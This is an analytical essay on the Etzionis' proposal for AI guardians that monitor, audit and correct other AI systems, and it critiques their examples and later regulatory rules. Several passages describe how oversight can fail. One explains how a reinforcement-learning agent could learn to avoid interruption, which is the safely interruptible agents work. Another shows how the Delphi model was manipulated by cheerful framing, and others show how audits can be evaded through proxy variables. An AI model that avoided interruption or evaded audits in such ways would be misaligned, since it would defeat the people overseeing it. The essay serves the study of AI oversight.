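# The Etzionis' proposal for AI guardians: AI programs that keep other AI systems within law and values

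## What the 2016 article proposed

An AI guardian is a program that monitors another AI system and corrects it when it strays from the law or from people's values. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, proposed the idea in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a three-page opinion piece published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in September 2016. They called the systems that do the first-line work, such as driving a car or sorting loan applications, "operational AI systems". Guardians would form a second layer above these, and the Etzionis wanted AI researchers to treat building that layer as "a major new mission".

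### The authors and the first version

Amitai Etzioni (1929–2023) came to AI late in a long career. According to the American Sociological Association's profile, *Amitai Etzioni*, he first made his name by studying organisations, including how they get their members to comply. He taught at Columbia University, advised the Carter White House and moved to George Washington University in 1980. The wider public knew him as the leading voice of communitarianism, a movement that pairs individual rights with duties to family, community and country. Its critics thought it threatened civil liberties, according to GW Today's *In Memoriam* (2023). His work on organisations clearly influenced the article on guardians, which starts from the observation that workers have supervisors, businesses have accountants and schoolteachers have principals.

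Oren Etzioni, born in 1964, joined the University of Washington in 1991. In September 2013 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen hired him to run a new non-profit research centre in Seattle, the Allen Institute for AI, which opened in January 2014, according to GeekWire. He led it until September 2022. He then founded TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that offered a detector of political deepfakes, and co-founded Vercept, a start-up whose software operated a computer using what appeared on its screen. Anthropic bought Vercept in February 2026, which he called "sad" in GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit for one of Seattle’s standout AI*. He still writes about the control of AI, and in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) he discussed his debate with the MIT professor Max Tegmark, in which they agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they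 need.

The Etzionis, father and son, first proposed guardians in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, a popular article that the technology news site Recode published on 4 February 2016. (It appears as a Vox article in Oren's list of works at the University of Washington because Vox later absorbed Recode.) They argued that many parties will build many AI systems, and that one system can check another, much as security software already monitors other software. In their view, people fear AI because they picture it as a single system. They compared their idea to markets and politics, where actors with conflicting interests restrain each other and laws forbid them to collude.

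Several cases in the Recode piece do not appear in the *Communications* article. One concerns Google, which a group called FairSearch had accused of tilting search results towards its own business. The Etzionis suggested that an AI audit could settle the matter without any person seeing Google's trade secrets. In another case, a program could infer that a woman has cancer from her missing several days of work each month and buying a wig and a large quantity of vitamins, and a bank could then call in her loan. If legislators banned the practice, an AI audit could check that companies obeyed. In February, the Etzionis proposed guardians that would "police" AI and in extreme cases shut programs down. By September, their tone was milder, and they had dropped the scheme of rival guardians that check one another.

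### Why people alone would not be enough

The Etzionis argued for three reasons that machines must do at least part of the oversight. First, AI systems keep learning after launch, so they may drift far from their programmers' guidelines, and nobody can follow the changes in real time and judge whether each is legal. Second, people cannot trace how the systems reach decisions. Third, the systems increasingly respond to their surroundings without waiting for a person.

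*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* uses a distinction between three sources of opacity drawn by Jenna Burrell, a scholar at Berkeley's School of Information. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. The public may lack the training to understand it. Or machine learning at scale, sometimes with many programmers working on one system, may produce something that even its makers cannot follow. Opacity is a reason to use an AI guardian only in the third case. A court order or a contract clause can end secrecy, and a guardian without access to a proprietary system is no better placed than a person without access. People who lack the training can hire an expert.

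The evidence for autonomy is weaker. The Etzionis wrote that AI systems "may even act in defiance of the guidelines the original programmers installed", and gave automatic emergency braking as a simple example. Drivers had complained that these brakes stopped the car for no reason, endangering the cars behind, and kept it going straight when the driver tried to steer away. Those are real faults, but a brake that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle is carrying out its designers' instructions badly, not defying them.

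*Keeping AI Legal*, a law-review article the Etzionis wrote in the same year, restates the case in terms of the people who now do the overseeing: auditors, accountants, inspectors and police. Its wording on learning is looser and has aged better. It says that AI programs "may change frequently", without specifying how they change.

### Four guardians for the law

The article in *Communications* describes four guardians that deal with the law, and adds a personal kind, the ethics bot, which would infer its owner's moral preferences.

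An interrogator establishes why something went wrong, or whether a company's account of its own software is true. The Etzionis imagined a firm that buys several hundred drones and sees a series of them crash. Workers who oppose drones might have sabotaged them, the design might be flawed, or the fault might lie in the AI that controls them. The Etzionis wrote that no human could give a definitive answer. This seems too strong, since crash investigators have long used wreckage and flight logs to tell sabotage from design flaws and software errors. An interrogator would be useful only if the fault lay inside a learned model that nobody could interpret.

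The Etzionis' best real case for an interrogator is a study of Google's advertisements. In 2015 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the International Computer Science Institute found that Google showed ads for high-paying executive jobs more often to users it took to be men. Their program, AdFisher, created simulated web users who differed only in the gender set in their Google profile, sent them to job sites, and counted the ads each group saw. Ads from a coaching service for jobs above $200,000 appeared 1,852 times for the "men" and 318 times for the "women". Google replied that it had not intended to discriminate and that the difference came from advertisers' preferences. The researchers could not tell from the outside whether Google, the advertisers or someone else had caused it. Their automated test established the effect a year before the Etzionis wrote, but establishing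 the intent, which the Etzionis wanted an interrogator to do, takes access to the inside of the system.

An AI interrogator is less necessary in the other two cases. Facebook had altered which of their friends' emotional posts users saw, without telling them, to study their reactions. The public learned of it because the researchers published the results. Twitter had deleted 125,000 accounts and said that all had links to the Islamic State. A board committee that doubted this could have asked a few people to read a random sample of the accounts.

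Auditors check decisions after they are made. To show the need for them, the Etzionis cited Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, on APACHE, a system that hospitals use for patients in intensive care. Wallach pointed out that a doctor may seem free to overrule APACHE, but that this can be very hard to do in a litigious society. The Etzionis concluded that hospitals will therefore want to audit such decisions and "cannot do so without an AI auditing system". Yet the best-known version of APACHE, from 1985, is an open scoring sheet. It adds up points for twelve physiological measurements, age and chronic illness, and a published formula turns the total into an estimated risk of death. It does not learn, and a statistician with the hospital's records can audit it. Auditing the score would also not resolve Wallach's worry, which was that doctors defer to it for fear of a lawsuit.

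The monitor runs at the same time as the operational system. In a self-driving car, it would "come along for the ride" and make sure the car's learning never led it to break the law.

Enforcers would be rare. If hackers repeatedly broke into a military contractor's computers, for example, an enforcer would first warn the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignored the warning, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend its security clearance. Oddly, this guardian oversees a company rather than an AI system.

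The Etzionis expected various parties to use guardians. Makers and owners of driverless cars would want monitors for their own protection, and programmers would build these in at their request. The drone buyer would commission an interrogator, the hospital would commission an auditor, and a board committee or an outside group might examine a company like Google or Facebook. After accidents, courts and law enforcement authorities would use guardians to decide who or what was liable and whether there was intent. The article does not specify who would run the enforcer, although only a government can suspend a clearance.

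The Etzionis insisted that guardians should not exert "strong" control, meaning control that is strict, powerful or rigid. They argued that an operational system needs latitude to act on what it learns, and that tight oversight would stifle innovation. The guardian's job is therefore to see that a system does not stray "unduly". Influence would also run both ways, as in the human hierarchies they took as their model, where a supervisor is supposed to listen to suggestions, and even demands, from subordinates. This approach is sensible for matters of judgement but harder to apply to a statute, which a system has either broken or not. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* offers no measure of how much straying is too much. It is also not obvious that a program able to suspend a contractor's clearance exerts only mild control.

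### The car that learns to speed

The Etzionis' main example is a driverless car that learns to speed by observing ordinary cars break the speed limit. They used it twice in three pages, to show what a monitor is for and to explain why car makers would want one. They did not cite a car that had done this.

Another source the Etzionis cite, a 2014 BBC report on Google's driverless cars, points to a different problem. Google's engineers had decided to let the car go up to ten miles an hour over the speed limit when the traffic around it was faster, because holding to the limit could be more dangerous. The car broke the law because its programmers had chosen to let it, not because it had learned to. The Etzionis define a guardian's task as verifying that systems have not strayed unduly from "the guidelines of their programmers", so a guardian built to that definition would have allowed the speeding.

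In 2017 they turned to a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on its Autopilot driver-assistance system was travelling at 74 miles an hour, where the limit was 65, when it drove into a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, established that here too a person had chosen the speed, since the driver had set the cruising speed less than two minutes before the impact.

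Catching a speeding car also takes very little intelligence. The guardian needs only the car's speed, the limit on that stretch of road and a rule that compares them. Speeding is therefore a very poor example for the Etzionis' argument, in *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI*, that ordinary software would not be enough to keep AI legal. They were probably right about much of the law, because judging whether a driver has left "reasonable" room for a cyclist takes more than comparing two numbers.

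The proposal also rests on the premise that AI systems keep learning while in use. The best-known systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly do not. A developer trains a large language model, fixes the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, and releases it. Every user then gets the same weights until the developer issues a new version. Driving software also generally reaches cars as updates that its maker has already trained and tested. A driving model trained to imitate recordings of human drivers could well learn to speed, but it would do so before release, when people have time to look for the fault.

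The premise that AI systems keep learning in use holds better for less conspicuous systems, such as those that rank advertisements or recommend videos, which often retrain on fresh data, in some cases daily. A language model with fixed weights can also behave differently from one week to the next, because it keeps notes from earlier sessions or because the developer has rewritten its standing instructions. So the idea that machines drift away from their makers unnoticed is partly right for some systems and misleading for others. For a model that changes from version to version, the natural form of oversight is to test each version thoroughly before release, which the Etzionis hardly discuss. Their argument about opacity applies even to systems that don't learn in use, as does a point they made only in passing about volume and speed. An AI system may make millions of decisions a day, and no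 staff of inspectors can read them as they happen.

### Three lines of research

The Etzionis closed their case with three suggestions for researchers, a sentence each.

The oldest approach is to write laws and values in a formal language. The Etzionis pointed to *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, a 1994 paper by Oren and Daniel Weld, a colleague at the University of Washington. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being, and Weld and Oren Etzioni asked what "injure" could mean to a program. Their agent was a "softbot", software that plans a sequence of actions to carry out tasks on a computer. A softbot told to free up disk space might delete irreplaceable files, since nothing in the goal forbids it. Weld and Oren Etzioni gave the user two ways to forbid it. With the first, *dont-disturb*, the user names a condition C, and if C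 holds before the agent starts, it must still hold after every step of the plan. The second, *restore*, is less strict. It lets the agent upset C along the way, as someone might move furniture to clean, but the agent must put it right by the end unless the goal requires otherwise. The planner then searches only for plans that respect these constraints.

This method defines harm exactly, but a person must list in advance the conditions that matter, and the agent must be able to predict what its actions will do. Both are hard to do on a city street. The method also has no guardian, since Weld and Oren Etzioni put the limits inside the operational system's own planner.

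Under the proposal for labelled datasets, researchers would collect legal and ethical conundrums, mark each with the desired outcome, and let a learning algorithm extract the pattern instead of writing the rules themselves. Researchers at Oren's institute later tried something similar with Delphi, a model released in 2021 and trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Its answers matched people's judgements in most ordinary cases, but members of the public soon found that they could get it to rate terrible acts as acceptable by adding a cheerful purpose to the question. A guardian trained this way would reproduce the judgements of whoever labelled the data, and it would have the same opacity that made guardians necessary.

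The Etzionis' last proposal was "AI operating systems" that make it easy to switch an AI off. They cited the work on "safely interruptible agents" that Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had published that same year. Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trial and reward. Suppose a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes in from outside, and its owner stops it whenever it rains. It earns less when it is stopped, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody wanted. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning rules under which interruptions don't change what the agent learns to do. One common rule, Q-learning, already works this way under suitable conditions. It values an action by the reward r plus the discounted worth of the *best* next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), whatever the robot actually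 does next, so a forced stop does not count against going outside. A related rule, Sarsa, uses the action that actually follows and so learns from the stops, but a small change to it removes the problem.

The result covers what an agent learns from past interruptions, but not an agent that understands its situation well enough to foresee the switch. As in the 1994 paper, the safeguard is a change that developers make to the operational system. So of the three lines of research, only the labelled datasets lead directly to a separate program that could judge another program.

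## How guardians would apply law and personal values

The Etzionis used two standards for judging AI programs, the law and personal values. A community enforces some of its values through laws, such as the rule that cars halt at a stop sign, and leaves other choices to each person, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis dealt with the law and referred readers to a companion paper of the same year, *AI Assisted Ethics*, for personal values. They separated the two because legislatures and courts settle which values the law enforces, whereas "there is no Supreme Court for ethics", and people work out shared morals by arguing with one another over time.

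Some decisions involve both law and personal values. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The law often requires the car to yield, but a considerate driver keeps more distance than the law requires. The car would treat the law as the minimum and add the extra distance its owner prefers.

### The bank and its loan software

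In the main legal example, which is hypothetical, Black applicants sue a bank for refusing them loans more often than white applicants. The bank replies that software has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank had prohibited it from using race or any stand-in for race, such as zip code. The plaintiffs then show that the bank refused some Black applicants whose credit scores were equal to or better than those of white applicants it accepted.

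That evidence establishes harm, but in the Etzionis' account the court must still settle intent and liability. The bank may have told the programmers to use race, even if it now denies it, or the program may have learned from the data that race is an efficient stand-in for class, education and geography. The law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The court could call an expert programmer, but the Etzionis expected her to testify that nobody can tell which explanation is right by reading the program, because it keeps no record of its steps. They wanted an interrogator, the guardian that investigates after the fact, to find the answer.

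The Etzionis supported the point about intent with a footnote to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an odd choice because that 1971 Supreme Court case allowed discrimination claims without proof of intent. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs, which shut out far more Black workers than white ones. The Court held that such requirements could be illegal, whatever the company intended, unless the job called for them. Lawyers dispute how far the same rule applies to lending, but where it does, plaintiffs can win without proving intent.

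The missing record is also less of an obstacle because a bank can keep a copy of its model and run an old application through it again, reproducing every step of the arithmetic. People lack a way to read those steps as reasons, but much of the evidence about intent lies outside the model, in the contract, the programmers' messages, earlier versions of the code and the list of facts in the training data. If race was not on that list, the program could only have inferred it from other information.

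*Keeping AI Legal* gives the example of a cancer patient whose bank calls in her loan. The interrogator has to establish whether the bank's program used records that someone had illegally taken from a hospital, or legally worked out her illness from her shopping. A court would probably learn more about that from the bank's data files than from its model.

### Testing the software from outside

In July 2019 Oren Etzioni and the data scientist Michael Li proposed a more concrete method, the automated audit, in an article for *Wired*. The audit sends an AI system many real or invented cases and compares its answers, without looking inside the system. The AdFisher study of Google's job advertisements had used much the same method.

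In an invented example, an auditor submits each of 1,000 loan applications twice, changing only the postcode, from a mostly white district to a mostly Black one. The program refuses 180 applications with the first postcode and 260 with the second, so at least 80 got a different answer. If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, chance cannot explain these differences. The program is using the postcode, which violates the bank's stipulation.

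The audit does not show how the postcode came to affect decisions. A programmer may have written in a penalty for the second district, or a learning algorithm trained on the bank's old decisions may have picked up the prejudices of past loan officers. Both programs could give identical answers to every possible application, so sending more applications would not distinguish them. An auditor with access to the training data, which an outsider does not have, could train a new model on it. If the new model also penalised the district, the data alone would be enough to produce the effect, but that would not prove what the programmers had done.

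The auditor must also guess what to change. If the program ignores postcodes but reacts to the shops where applicants use their cards, the two totals will match and the discrimination will continue. The audit also doesn't establish how large a difference is unlawful. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators treat a hiring rate as suspect when it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. In the invented example, the program accepts 740 applications from one district and 820 from the other, a ratio of about nine-tenths, so the bank would pass that test.

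Access is a practical problem too. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Deb Raji points out that journalists, academics and other outside auditors have had a real effect on AI systems in use but have little support and no legal protection, and that many companies have become good at avoiding them. An auditor friendly to the company creates a different danger, which German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes as false assurance. A bank could commission the postcode test, pass it and advertise the result while its program went on using card purchases. Drawing on financial auditing, Farley and Lansang (2025) argue in *AI Auditing* that governments should require audits and professional auditors should carry them out. The automated audit would suit such auditors well, provided they choose the tests themselves.

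### Override and the off switch

The Etzionis also considered when a person should be able to overrule a machine. A passenger who sees people trapped in a burning car should be able to stop and help, and someone with a medical emergency may need to speed to a hospital. But drunk or furious drivers would abuse this power, and cars that coordinate their movements would lose some of the added safety if any passenger could override them.

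The Etzionis started from how free societies treat tools in general. The law rarely stops people from modifying what they own, and mostly punishes misuse afterwards. For cars, the Etzionis added a safeguard. Passengers could override the car at will, but a program would assess each override, and if the person then drove dangerously, it would steer the car to the side of the road and stop. The program would have to distinguish a father speeding to the hospital from a drunk driver speeding home, which it could not do from speed alone. The Etzionis admitted that the programs of 2016 might not be capable of the task.

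*Keeping AI Legal* ends with a call for an easily found off switch on every smart machine, which would give people ultimate control over both operational programs and guardians. This seems to conflict with letting guardians overrule their users. The Etzionis respond in footnote 53 by distinguishing how a person uses a machine from whether they use it at all. A car's monitor governs people while they drive, but they can escape its control by idling the car or not using it.

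An off switch works for a private car that is standing still. At seventy miles an hour, cutting everything at once would be dangerous, so the switch would have to trigger a controlled stop, which some program would have to carry out. The footnote is also little help to a passenger who thinks the guardian itself is faulty, since she can only obey it or leave the car. And the person a machine harms often doesn't control the switch. For example, an applicant refused by a bank's loan software can't turn it off, because only the bank can do that.

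### Guardians for surveillance

The Etzionis argued that free societies do not really want full enforcement of the law. Most citizens have at some point smoked a joint, driven too fast after a few drinks or failed to pay a gift tax. Warrants must specify what the police are looking for, partly so that officers cannot search a person's life for any offence they might find. AI makes such searches easy. The Etzionis cited Microsoft's Domain Awareness System, first tested in New York City in 2012, which combines data from street cameras, speed cameras, licence-plate readers and radiation detectors and stores it for five years or more.

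The Etzionis proposed new laws requiring toll booths and street cameras to automatically erase what they record after a short period, except in special situations such as a terrorist attack or a child's abduction. The laws would let programs compile and analyse only the less sensitive kinds of personal information, and would bar anyone from using it to work out sensitive facts. Governments would also require AI guardians to audit and monitor surveillance programs.

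Checking the erasure rule takes little more than reading the dates on stored files. A guardian is better suited to checking the ban on inferring sensitive facts, because an automated audit could test whether changing a person's recorded purchases changes the program's estimate of her health.

The Etzionis praised car monitors because the monitors "would not tire of constantly checking the speed limit", which comes close to the full enforcement they rejected a few pages later. A monitor that prevents speeding is gentler than a fine, since nobody gets punished. But if it logs every trip, the police will have new records to search for offenses they had no reason to suspect.

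### Polls and menus

The Etzionis rejected community polls as a guide to values outside the law because the results depend on who answers, who asks, and how the pollster words and orders the questions. The same people may also answer differently the second time. People belong to several communities at once, and a value they agree on in general may not be specific enough for a programmer to act on. Many people want to protect the environment, for instance, but disagree about whether a car should idle at a stop sign. However, the Etzionis thought some kind of poll may be unavoidable for machines that a whole community uses, such as cameras in public places that pick out uncivil behaviour.

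The Etzionis objected to menus of settings because users would tire of them. Users already complained that Facebook's five main privacy settings were complicated, and a Google representative had spoken of up to a hundred options. Few people would work through such lists for every car, thermostat and shopping program they own. In 2017, Etzioni and Etzioni added evidence from retirement saving and organ donation that most people stick with the default even when the choice is a plain yes or no. A menu would therefore often leave the moral choice to whoever set the default.

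### Reading values from conduct

The alternative was an ethics bot, which would infer its owner's values from thousands of pieces of information about her past behavior and pass them on to her machines. If she bought recycled paper, drove a Prius, gave to the Sierra Club and never bought Styrofoam cups, the bot would infer that she cared about the environment. It would then have her car buy cleaner fuel and use the air conditioning only in hot weather.

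A bot can easily turn a value into the wrong instruction. In the 2016 version of this example, the bot has the environmentalist's car idle its engine at stops, while in the 2017 version it turns the engine off. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, illustrates the same difficulty. A shopper who holds the value of "universalism" might support local businesses, choose eco-friendly products or buy whatever lasts longest. A bot that correctly identified her value would still have to choose among these.

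The Etzionis offered the Nest thermostat as a simple ethics bot that already worked, with more than a million users by 2017. It observed a household for a week, recorded the temperatures people chose, and saved energy when its motion sensor detected nobody at home. But a low setting may reflect a tight budget or a warm jumper as easily as concern for the climate. A thermostat can work without identifying the reason for the setting, but an ethics bot has to identify it in order to apply the same reason to a car.

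The Etzionis favored relying on conduct because what people say often matches poorly with what they do. A man may claim to attend church regularly, for example, while his bot finds that he usually plays golf during services. Some recent evidence supports them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted an AI's help, but urgency had almost no bearing on their choices. The effort a task required predicted those choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6, although people ranked it lower.

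Conduct can also be a misleading guide to a person's values. The golfer may believe that he ought to be in church but lack the will to go. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers asked them to build a feed for an imagined user according to that user's values. The participants produced feeds of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and found them more satisfying. A bot that learned from these participants' clicks would have got their values wrong. The researchers deliberately excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study does not show how common the mismatch is.

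The two studies are compatible. Someone deciding whether she wants help with an email faces little temptation, so her choice is good evidence of what she wants. A news feed that maximises engagement exploits the moments when people act against their own judgement. What people do is therefore the weakest evidence of what they want in the situations where moral guidance would help most.

To help people resist temptation, the Etzionis proposed that ethics bots support precommitment, or binding oneself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. A driver could set his bot to refuse any override he attempts out of road rage, or to mute the horn if he blows it long, hard and often. But a bot that learns from conduct would have a record of years of furious honking. He would have to tell it that he would rather stop, and the Etzionis gave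 less weight to what people say than to what they do. Precommitment also limits their promise that people can override the bot at any point.

### One profile for every machine

The Etzionis thought that a single bot could serve all of a person's machines because people bring the same basic values to different pursuits. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) found more variation than that. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs, and a language model scored their conversations on ten values, such as achievement, security and tradition. From the scores alone, a classifier matched conversations it had not seen to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing. Participants had also noted beforehand how they thought they differed between relationships, and their notes tended to match the software's results. The sample is small, and what people express in chats is not the same as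 how they shop or drive. But someone who defers to her mother and argues with her colleagues may well want a program to act differently when it writes to each of them.

An ethics bot may also misjudge its owner's values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot over a month, then had an AI predict their answers to a standard questionnaire about values. The predictions agreed moderately with the participants' own answers, but the AI tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition. An ethics bot with that bias would pass it on to every machine a traditional user owned. The user might not notice, since 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The Etzionis could reply that the AI was more accurate than the questionnaire, and nobody has an independent measure of a person's values to check this against.

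Other researchers have gone back to asking users about their values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a language model gets its user's values from a questionnaire, and the system identifies which ones are relevant to a request before it adjusts the answer. Filling out one form is much less tiring than choosing a hundred settings, so this method avoids most of the Etzionis' objection to menus, but their objection to self-report still applies.

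### When the bot gets its owner right

An ethics bot can also do harm by accurately following its user's values. The Etzionis accepted in 2016 that a bot for a purely selfish user would look for the lowest price and the best quality, and would disregard allegations that the seller pays below the minimum wage, pollutes or employs people in unsafe workplaces overseas. It would give to charity only for the tax deduction or the goodwill.

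In 2017 the Etzionis answered the worry about harmful preferences by saying that ethics bots act only where the law leaves a choice, and that society has decided, "rightly or wrongly", that such choices do no significant harm. This answers the worry about an owner who likes to speed past schools, because speeding is illegal. It is a much weaker answer for workers overseas, who have no vote in the shopper's country. A selfish shopper can ignore those workers without a bot, but a bot would do so on every purchase and never give him an occasion to hesitate.

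In the same article, Etzioni and Etzioni warned against letting cars learn ethics from the behaviour of millions of drivers, because the cars would learn what is common rather than what is ethical. They exempted ethics bots, arguing that these bots stay within the law. But a bot that studies one person has a similar problem, since it learns what that person habitually does.

Privacy is another difficulty, and the two 2016 papers are in tension over it. The Etzionis wanted to ban surveillance programs from using harmless information to work out sensitive facts. An ethics bot routinely does this, as when it infers a man's religious observance from his golf and parking habits. The Etzionis answered that nobody has to use a bot, that data brokers already hold most of the information, and that the law could protect a bot's contents as it does medical records. Consent does make a difference, but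 the bot would still gather scattered facts into a moral profile that a hacker, an employer or a spouse's divorce lawyer would want to read.

Philosophers have discussed a similar idea to the ethics bot, an AI that advises people on moral questions. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, consider a person who wants to become more moral by her own values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider the risk that people who rely on such advice become less skilled at moral judgement. The risk seems greater with an ethics bot, because it instructs machines directly instead of leaving the decision to the person, as an adviser does.

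The Etzionis also described a use that avoids most of this danger, because the program supplies a record and the person decides what to do about it. People could consult their bots to examine themselves. A man might discover that he had given less to charity over ten years than he thought, and tell his financial app to give more.

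## Guardians and the case for limited regulation

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2017), the Etzionis argued that governments should leave AI research alone and restrict only a few dangerous uses of AI. They agreed with a Stanford study panel that rules for "AI" in general would be misguided, since AI has no clear definition and its risks differ by field. They also doubted that any international regime could control work that governments, companies and universities in many countries were already doing.

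The Etzionis' main argument was that slowing the whole field of AI would put its benefits at risk. AI was already helping to detect cancer and prevent aircraft collisions, and a surgical robot had stitched a cut intestine better than human surgeons, although people had to help it in 40% of the trials. The argument works best against a ban or a moratorium. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, whom the Etzionis named among the advocates of regulation, had proposed a milder measure, an agency that would certify AI programs as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified programs but would face stricter liability for any harm.

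The Etzionis thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was too speculative to justify even voluntary limits on the whole field. They left the subject to "conferences and workshops", partly because they believed machines have no goals of their own. They also called for a review of the evidence on jobs and, if the findings were bad enough, a national commission to consider responses such as a basic income or a shorter working week.

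### Guardians for weapons

The Etzionis made an exception for autonomous weapons, supporting a pause in developing them until countries agreed on limits. Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator, had called for a moratorium on armed robots in 2013. An open letter first presented in 2015 and signed by more than 20,000 people went further, asking the UN to ban the development of AI weapons that could escape meaningful human control. The Etzionis admitted that such weapons are harder to define than landmines or nuclear bombs, because much military software already makes some decisions by itself. They therefore distinguished weapons that need a person to choose the target and order the attack, weapons that can attack by themselves but that a person can override, and weapons that operate with no human input. They hoped that all countries, including Russia, China and North Korea, could agree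 to ban at least the fully autonomous ones.

Guardians would supplement any treaty and keep a weapon within limits that people had set in advance. A guardian would stop the weapon from attacking places that the US military rules out as targets, such as mosques, schools and dams, and from relying on a single source of intelligence. It would also call off an attack if a child ran into the target area, which the Etzionis thought only a program could do in time. People would keep the power to shut everything down, for instance when the enemy surrendered.

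The list of forbidden places is the easiest of these limits to enforce, because a program can compare a target's coordinates with a database. But a guardian that checked only the list would block some lawful attacks, because a school can lose its protection while soldiers are firing from it. That error is tolerable, but the guardian would also make the unacceptable error of allowing some unlawful attacks. An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The rule about sources is also hard to enforce, because two reports may come from the same informant.

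The argument from speed creates a different problem. If only a program can stop an attack in time, the person supervising the weapon can't, so the human override that is supposed to distinguish the weapon from a fully autonomous one is mostly nominal.

Wendell Wallach, the Yale ethicist whom the Etzionis had cited on hospital software, thought they had misunderstood the weapons debate. In his reply, *Eyes on AI* (2017), he noted that they never mentioned international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Their examples of weapons under human control were Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and South Korea's sentry robots on the border with the North. Both are defensive systems, which the proposed bans did not target. Wallach thought the central question was what kind of "meaningful human control" a killing requires, even when a person is formally in charge. He was right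 about that, and the Etzionis' own point about speed shows why. He was less fair in accusing them of suggesting that a ban would hinder robots that clear mines or rescue the wounded. They had only asked whether it is ethical to send a person to do such work if a robot can do it as well.

Wallach's broader complaint was that the article made AI seem to need very little governance. He agreed that fear of superintelligence does not justify regulating all development, but thought someone must still monitor discoveries and decide which systems are safe to deploy. He considered existing laws and agencies inadequate for this, and expected governance to rely increasingly on industry standards and engineering safeguards, backed by an enforcement regime.

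A guardian is an engineering safeguard, so Wallach's position allows for it, but the Etzionis' 2017 article does not provide the enforcement. They expected guardians to compete on reputation, as auditors do, so that "those who do seek oversight" would choose the reliable ones. Such competition would not make an army or a company use a guardian if it did not want one.

### From three rules to five

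Oren Etzioni soon wrote about regulation on his own. In September 2017 he argued in the *New York Times*, in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that governments should regulate the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of driverless cars, instead of trying to define and restrain the field. He offered three rules, inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics:

- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
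- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without the explicit approval of the source.

To support the first rule, Oren wanted to amend the common law so that nobody could escape blame by saying their AI had done something they could not understand or anticipate. His example for the second was Jill Watson, a program that worked as a teaching assistant on a Georgia Tech course and fooled the students. For the third, the op-ed mentions smart speakers, talking toys and cleaning robots that map people's homes.

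He added two more rules in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, his side of a debate in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2018. One was "Don't weaponize AI." This was stricter than his position the year before, when he and his father proposed guardians to keep autonomous weapons within limits and his op-ed objected to AI weapons that violate treaties. The other rule was that AI must not increase any existing bias.

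The rule on bias is easy to meet because it only forbids AI from adding bias. If a bank's loan officers have long refused too many qualified Black applicants, a program that refuses exactly as many complies. The bank could still be liable under discrimination law, but that falls under the separate rule about obeying existing law. Oren worried that algorithms strengthen the patterns in their data, and he wanted regulators to require mathematical methods that prevent this.

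He left enforcement to existing bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because he thought a single new AI regulator would probably be unworkable. If a driverless car crashed, its owner would be responsible at first, and the manufacturer would share the blame if a defect had contributed. He conceded that the privacy rule would need new legislation and that some future applications might have no regulator.

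The 2018 article does not mention guardians, although Oren and his father had called them "a major new mission" two years earlier. Some of its demands seem to require guardians. Oren wanted AI to be interpretable and transparent so that people could understand its decisions, but in 2016 he had argued that people could not do this without help from other AI programs.

The omission may mean little, since a short article about legal duties need not explain how companies would meet them. Anyone legally responsible for what a car does has a good reason to buy a monitor for it. But the rule on responsibility also makes one kind of guardian, the interrogator, less necessary. In the Etzionis' bank example, the court needed an interrogator to establish intent. If "My A.I. did it" is no excuse, the bank is liable regardless of intent, and intent affects at most the size of the penalty. Under the five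 rules, then, guardians are optional tools for companies that want to stay within the law, and regulation can go ahead even if no one manages to build them. The automated audit that Oren proposed in 2019 fits this more modest role.

### The case for waiting

On the other side of the 2018 debate, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer (2018) thought even five rules were too many. In *Regulators should allow the greatest space for AI innovation*, they argued for "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new technologies freely and the law mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong. They contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which governments would set limits in advance.

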